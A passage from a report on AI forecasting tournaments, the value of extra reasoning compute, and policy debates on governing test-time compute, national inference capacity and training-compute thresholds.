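| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* concludes that the Pros' small lead over the bots in 2026 was not statistically significant. The bots had 90 minutes per question, while the Pros had three days and could discuss the questions with one another. But the comparison covered only 99 shared questions, and nine of the ten Pros individually did better than every bot.

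On 5 September 2026, an AI won a Metaculus seasonal cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the top two places.

A cup is a less rigorous comparison than the one between teams, because forecasters who skip questions or start late earn fewer points. Only 54 of the 1,130 people in the spring 2026 cup answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Telling the Future compares cup results to exhibition matches, although its author works with Preseen, a company that enters the cups.

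Companies also cite their profits on prediction markets. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the American market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. With so many people trading, some will make very large gains by luck, and people who lose money don't usually announce it.

In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. That projection was for models with a standard prompt, whereas the most successful systems are usually specialised. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialised systems, so any advantage from owning one may not last long.

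### What effort, averaging and search add

Unlike Payne's games, the forecasting tournaments include a controlled test of reasoning effort. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much they reasoned. The bot that reasoned more won in all eight pairs. If effort made no difference, this would happen once in 256 times, but the eight results aren't fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. The table shows three of the pairs, with points measured relative to the other bots.

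| Model | Standard reasoning | More reasoning | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.56 | 11.32 | 6.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.20 | 8.94 | 2.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.47 | 8.62 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.1's gain is roughly equivalent to giving the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a 64% chance instead of 60%. This is good evidence that longer reasoning improves forecasts, though modestly. The bots already combined five forecasts for each question, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from repetition.

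When runs give different probabilities for an event, the average of their forecasts always gets a better Brier score than the runs do on average. Suppose two runs give 60% and 90%. Whether or not the event happens, the score of their average, 75%, is 0.0225 better than the average of their two scores. Averaging forecasts doesn't require anyone to judge which run is right, as choosing between two programs would. But it removes only the disagreement between runs. If every run overestimates the chance of war by 20 points, so does the average.

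In practice, combining bots helped little. Against the Pros, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, a difference Metaculus can't distinguish from noise. Teams of more than ten did worse because each added bot was a weaker forecaster. This test combined different bots, so it doesn't measure the effect of running one model many times.

The results on search are mixed. Metaculus compared eleven bots running DeepSeek-R1 with different ways of finding information, including none, and found no clearly best provider. The leading one scored 3.47, with a confidence interval from −2.04 to 8.99. Search had a much larger effect in a test of another system, the AIA Forecaster. Metaculus reports that the system's Brier score on live questions was 3.6 times as high without search. If this was the same test in which the full system scored 0.100, the score without search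 was about 0.36, worse than answering 50% every time. Models can't get recent news by reasoning alone, but once they have a reliable source, the choice of provider seems to matter little.

In autumn 2025, the top five bots with complete forecasting harnesses, which combine these methods, beat the plain version of their model by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus equates this with about nine months of model progress. That estimate is probably too high, because it compares the plain model with the five best of many attempts at a harness. Winning bots made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others, but their makers may have been more skilled in other ways.

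One of the easiest ways to improve a bot's forecasts is to correct them using its past record, which requires no reasoning from the bot. If events it gave a 70% chance have happened 78% of the time, its developer can adjust future forecasts to match. A version of this correction, called Platt scaling, lowered bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The Forecasting Research Institute measured the same improvement over a year among the leading models on ForecastBench, though the questions were different.

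Developers can test such changes faster on events that have already happened. Hindustan Times notes that they can clear a bot's memory, give it only the information available at the time and run it again, which is impossible with a person. But the answer can leak in through a search result or the model's training. Metaculus therefore doesn't accept several earlier claims of superforecaster-level accuracy that relied on past questions, and considers live tournaments better evidence.

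### Choices that events can't check

Forecasting is only part of strategy. A planner also has to think of options and compare what would happen under each. Suppose a government asks a model how likely war is if it imposes a blockade and how likely it is if it negotiates, then uses both forecasts to choose. If it negotiates, events will provide some evidence about the negotiation forecast, but nobody will find out whether the blockade forecast was right.

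Astral Codex Ten reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, will Y happen?") than on ordinary ones when tested about a year ago by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think models are still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. Even a correct conditional forecast may not identify a cause. For example, wars might be more common after blockades because governments impose blockades in crises that are already dangerous.

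An opponent can also change its behaviour in response to a plan, whereas the price of oil doesn't depend on what a bot predicts in a tournament. In Payne's games, the models could respond to each other's moves, and their predictions of those moves could be scored. The scores measure how well one model predicts another, but they can't show how well it would predict a human leader or whether deeper planning would give its user a strategic advantage.

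Long-range forecasts take years to check. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system started three subagents and read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. If the rate doesn't halve, the 7% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.005, while a 1% forecast would have scored 0.0001. Only a large set of similar questions could show which forecaster is better. Nobody can build such a set for nuclear strategy, because no two states have ever fought a nuclear war.

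## Expert interviews and policy analyses of the shift

Governments rely heavily on expert judgement about AI because most strategic questions can't be tested in advance. For OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security and used their answers to analyse how AI might change relations between states. Other analysts have asked what happens to AI regulation when a model's ability depends partly on how much computing power its user can afford.

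### Eighteen interviews

The OpenAI paper acknowledges conversations with 18 people. Most are former US officials or leaders of national laboratories, such as H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, and Thom Mason of Los Alamos, and one is OpenAI's chief economist. They aren't a representative sample of experts, because OpenAI chose whom to ask and all 18 have held posts at American institutions. The paper also uses phrases such as "often highlighted" instead of stating how many of them held each view.

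None of the experts interviewed was confident about predicting AI's effects. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared the armed forces to someone sitting before a feast with a jaw wired shut. He thought AI's military impact would depend mostly on how well they absorbed the technology.

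The warning that reasoning makes a model's abilities harder to determine comes without measurements, but the UK AI Security Institute's compute curves support it for cyber tasks.

OpenAI has an interest in the subject, because it sells the computing that the paper describes as a possible source of national power. Achiam, who co-wrote the paper, writes in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, in OpenAI's newsletter, that test-time compute has surprising implications for "contests between nations". In the same issue, OpenAI's head of national security policy warns that governments may lose time to competitors if they wait for certainty. Governments that follow this advice may well become OpenAI's customers.

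But Pruet held similar views before the OpenAI paper. Writing from Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argued in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the current US defence programme can't protect the country against AI-enabled threats on its own.

### Deterrence, resources and secrets

Pruet and colleagues describe three ways AI could change international security, one of which is by affecting deterrence and military force. America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, for example, deter an attack only as long as they are hard to find. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve had gone on its first deployment.

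The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely it is. It quotes the head of Microsoft, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. It also quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down by getting better predictions out of wrong theories.

Another pathway concerns the resources a state needs, which may come to include computing. The last concerns how well states understand their rivals. The paper distinguishes social secrets from technological ones. A cabinet's discussion of war plans is a social secret, which an AI might partly infer from patterns in how people behave. Public-key cryptography was once a technological secret, which Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered and kept to itself for years before others published it. A capable enough reasoning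 system could rediscover such a secret inside a data centre, without any spying that the other side could detect.

### A trap at the sixth decision

The paper's most specific argument about reasoning is that a gradual increase in computing power can bring a sudden strategic advantage. It defines a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a system can reliably evaluate consequences. A trap is a move that seems attractive to a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead. If only one side can see that far, it can set traps that the other won't avoid.

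For example, an army considers moving its fuel depot to a port it has just captured. At each of the next five decisions, the shorter supply route adds 1 point. At the sixth, the enemy can close the strait leading to the port, which subtracts 20 points. Leaving the depot where it is scores 0. Each decision has ten options and the planner checks every sequence, so looking d decisions ahead means checking 10<sup>d</sup> sequences.

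| Sequences the planner can check | Decisions ahead | Estimated value of moving | Choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | +4 | Move |
| 100,000 | 5 | +5 | Move |
| 900,000 | 5 | +5 | Move |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | −15 | Stay |

Increasing the number of sequences from 100,000 to 900,000 doesn't change the result, but a further 11% increase in computing saves the army 15 points. Before that increase, extra planning makes the mistake look slightly better.

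The jump assumes that all the danger lies at one depth, that the planner evaluates every position correctly, and that it has no other way to notice the problem, such as a rule against relying on a single strait. If a system judges each step correctly only 90% of the time, it gets all six right 53% of the time, and the jump is about half as large. If the traps in a campaign lie evenly at depths from 3 to 12, the planner finds another tenth of them with each tenfold increase in computing. Its advantage then grows steadily with the logarithm of computing, even though it detects each trap suddenly.

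The example also assumes that the planner can't tell which options deserve attention. With ten options per decision, a country with ten times its rival's computing can look only one decision further ahead. A planner that considers only three options per decision needs 729 sequences to look six decisions ahead, instead of a million. Better judgement, from training or from an experienced staff officer, can therefore cut the computing needed more than a thousandfold.

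Pruet and colleagues support the argument by citing a 2023 method for searching through a model's reasoning steps and a 2004 economics paper on how people reason about one another in games. They don't measure any system's planning depth or the depth of real traps. The closest evidence comes from the UK institute's simulated corporate network, where progress rose smoothly with the token budget but models completed the whole attack only at large budgets. This pattern resembles the example, although nobody was setting traps in the simulation.

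The risk of war depends partly on whether AI's advantage arrives suddenly. If AI's benefits grow gradually, a country that has fallen behind loses more by attacking its rival than by waiting. If a small lead could soon become decisive, the weaker country has more reason to strike first. The paper adds an intermediate case, "spiky" AI that is extraordinary only in narrow areas such as cybersecurity. Governments act on what they believe, so an untested theory that the advantage will arrive suddenly could itself make a crisis more dangerous.

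### Counting a country's tokens

Pruet and colleagues propose two national measures. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can run trained models (inference) to deliver tokens, or other useful output, at a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and when the capacity is ready.

Suppose country A can produce 10 trillion tokens a day and country B only 2 trillion. A's data centres belong to companies with other customers, and its government needs 30 days to redirect the data centres. B's government can redirect its own in two days. In a ten-day crisis, B's government gets 16 trillion tokens and A's gets none. A's total doesn't catch up with B's until day 37. Measured by National Inference Compute alone, A would have a fivefold advantage throughout.

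Most of the difficulty lies in defining "at a given quality". A better model may need far fewer tokens for the same result, so token counts mean little without a standard set of tasks, and the ranking of countries could change with the tasks. A large total also doesn't ensure that anyone uses the output well. The paper estimates that in a day America's AI chips can already produce several times as much text as all the books ever written, but acknowledges that this hasn't yet changed the foundations of national power.

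### Computing for answers and computing for training data

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) distinguishes the computing that a model uses to answer its users from the computing that a developer uses to generate training material for the next model. Much of the policy debate depends on this distinction.

If most of the growth in computing goes into answering users, powerful models become expensive to run. A developer that finishes training a model can use the same chips to run it, perhaps as millions of copies. If each task takes 100 times as much computing, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than employing people, which would give governments time to study the systems before they spread.

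Access to a model's weights would also matter somewhat less, because someone who steals them or downloads an open model avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every long answer. Ord makes an exception for an attacker who needs only a few excellent answers, for instance about obtaining a chemical weapon, and for whom more models become good enough.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, includes a rough formula for computing use that shows why the number of tasks matters. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens that writes 1,000 tokens per answer, answering uses more computing in total than training did after about 10 billion answers. The formula leaves out constants, and training takes about three times as much computing per token as answering does, so 30 billion is closer. A company that serves the public can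 reach that many answers, but an attacker with one target never will, and can use an enormous amount of computing on each answer.

If the growth instead goes into training, a developer can have a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Its network guided a search through possible moves, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search chose. Within three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The final network played at a professional level even without search.

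| | Computing goes into answering users | Computing goes into training data |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that the same chips can run | Far fewer | About as many as before |
| Open or stolen weights | Somewhat less useful, except for a few hard tasks | More useful, because the ability is in the weights |
| Training-compute thresholds | Miss the extra ability | Count the extra computing |
| What outsiders can see | Abilities of released models, if testers pay for long runs | Little until the developer releases the new model |

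Ord cautions that the cycle might stall for language models because many subjects have no equivalent of winning a game. As of October 2025, he had seen no developer use the cycle successfully for language models. In practice, developers do both, since the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models already generates huge numbers of long attempts.

### Rules that count only training

Several governments have used training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, to decide which models need closer oversight. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California's law uses 10<sup>26</sup>, as did a since-revoked US executive order. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU and US federal thresholds, and the British code of practice still being developed, attach no duty to the compute a model uses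 after training.

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much computing to answer and performs like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>. The Forethought version included a rule of thumb behind this figure:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of test-time compute

In this case, that gives 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 26.8. In February 2025, Ord wrote that this kind of scaling could derail governance based on training compute. By October, he wrote only that it would complicate such governance, and added that the most capable models would probably still be those with the most training.

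Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, below the European threshold, and that R1 matched OpenAI's o1. This widely cited example is weaker evidence for the benefit of reasoning than it appears, because o1 also reasons at length and the match could come from efficient training. R1's lead over DeepSeek's own chat model on the same base is better evidence that reasoning raised its ability.

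European rules also take account of more than training compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities. The paper argues for doing so with ESM3, a protein model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. According to Ord, the Act's code of practice also requires developers to account for test-time compute.

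Proposals to close the gap differ over what the law should regulate. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including test-time compute in any measure of performance. The Forethought version objects that such a threshold would depend on how someone uses a model, whereas current rules cover the model itself. Caparelli Piochi would have developers declare the largest reasoning budget they offer, run safety tests at that budget, and keep reasoning logs for high-risk uses. This could work for a company that controls access to its model, but the developer of an open model can't limit how much compute others use to run it.

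Regulators could also monitor computing directly. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. None is adequate against a state that runs its own systems. A companion study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), adds that hardware monitors can currently distinguish training from ordinary use by their different patterns of computation, but this difference may fade.

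### How far extra tokens replace training

In August 2026, MIRI published an analysis in which Fernando Ruiloba Portilla uses public benchmark data to test Ord's concern. MIRI has an interest in the answer because it has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, though the analysis doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and by tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> needed 1.6 million. He concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more test-time compute, but his token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in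 compute may be even less, because smaller models use less compute per token. If the less-trained models had about a third as many parameters, as the usual scaling rule implies, they would need only about 4.5 times as much compute.

His exchange rate is almost the same as Ord's, since 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43. The disagreement is over how far the exchange can go. At this rate, matching a model with 1,000 times the training would take about four orders of magnitude more test-time compute, but Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period he examined. More training also gave higher scores at every token budget.

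These plateaus may be weak evidence about long agent runs. If the token totals cover one pass through GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, they come to roughly 560 and 8,000 tokens per question, compared with the tens of millions that the UK institute allows for one cyber task. The groups also contain different models, so the curves don't show what happens when a single model gets a larger budget. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, which matters most to an attacker who can check the results.

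The benefit of extra tokens also varied by task. Of two OpenAI models released together, the larger gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller on scientific programming, but the smaller gained more on a customer-service test. A law that set a single exchange rate would therefore be wrong for many tasks.

### Abilities that a developer can't test

Test-time compute is one of several ways to get better performance from a finished model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the resulting improvements "non-model gains", which also include gains from a better harness. Google's Big Sleep, for instance, combined a model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software vulnerability.

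Restricted assets could also make a model more capable. An intelligence agency could give a model its list of undisclosed software flaws, or a weapons laboratory could add classified data. The developer has neither, so its safety tests can't show what the model would do with them. This is a serious problem for estimating military uses from public evaluations, and the size of the gain is unknown outside the agencies that hold the data.

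Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers assess what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. They also discuss oversight of cloud providers and of companies that build on models. Most of them work for a developer, so they have some interest in spreading responsibility more widely, though they still want developers to test their models.

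They acknowledge the objection that most striking results come from frontier models, which would make the model the best place to intervene. They answer that even if frontier models don't improve, cheaper ways to improve weaker models increase the number of people who can do harm. Monitoring for unusual computing use may not catch those people, since the UK institute's long cyber runs were cheap enough that they would hardly stand out on a cloud provider's bill.

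### Falling costs and slow institutions

The fall in the number of copies that Ord describes may not last long. MIRI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls by a median of 73-fold a year. At that rate, a task that uses a hundred times as much computing costs no more than the original after about 13 months. At MIRI's more conservative estimate of 27-fold a year, this takes about 17 months. A high price therefore keeps a particular ability from most users only briefly, even if the newest abilities stay expensive.

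Distillation shortens the delay further by moving the ability into a smaller, cheaper model. Caparelli Piochi concedes that his reforms don't cover this. The smaller model could stay below a training threshold and work without a reasoning budget so large that the developer would have to declare it.

If Danzig is right, slow adoption could leave a country that leads in National Inference Compute without much military benefit for years, because its forces would have to change doctrine, training and procurement. OpenAI's newsletter calls the gap between what AI can do and what institutions do with it a "capability overhang", and warns that it can close faster than planners expect. Small groups of attackers, like the novices in RAND's hacking study, have less to reorganise, so they may benefit from reasoning systems before large armies do.

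### What argument can establish without measurements

Policy analysis can establish what follows from stated assumptions, such as how many copies of a model the same chips can run if each copy needs more compute. Reading the law can show that a threshold leaves out test-time compute. Interviews can show what officials believe and which facts would change their plans.

Even careful ratings are no substitute for measuring the size of an effect. A second rater checked seven of Ansari's 20 mechanisms and agreed on five, which shows that two people judged them similarly, but not whether the mechanisms would work against an adversary.

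The planning-depth argument would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could write planning problems with traps at known depths, from two to twelve decisions, and give one model each problem at several token budgets. If the model began to avoid traps of each depth at a clear budget, the threshold would exist for those problems. If its success rose slowly at every depth, the advantage from more computing would be gradual. Researchers would then have to find out how deep the traps in real campaigns lie, perhaps from records of past logistics failures.
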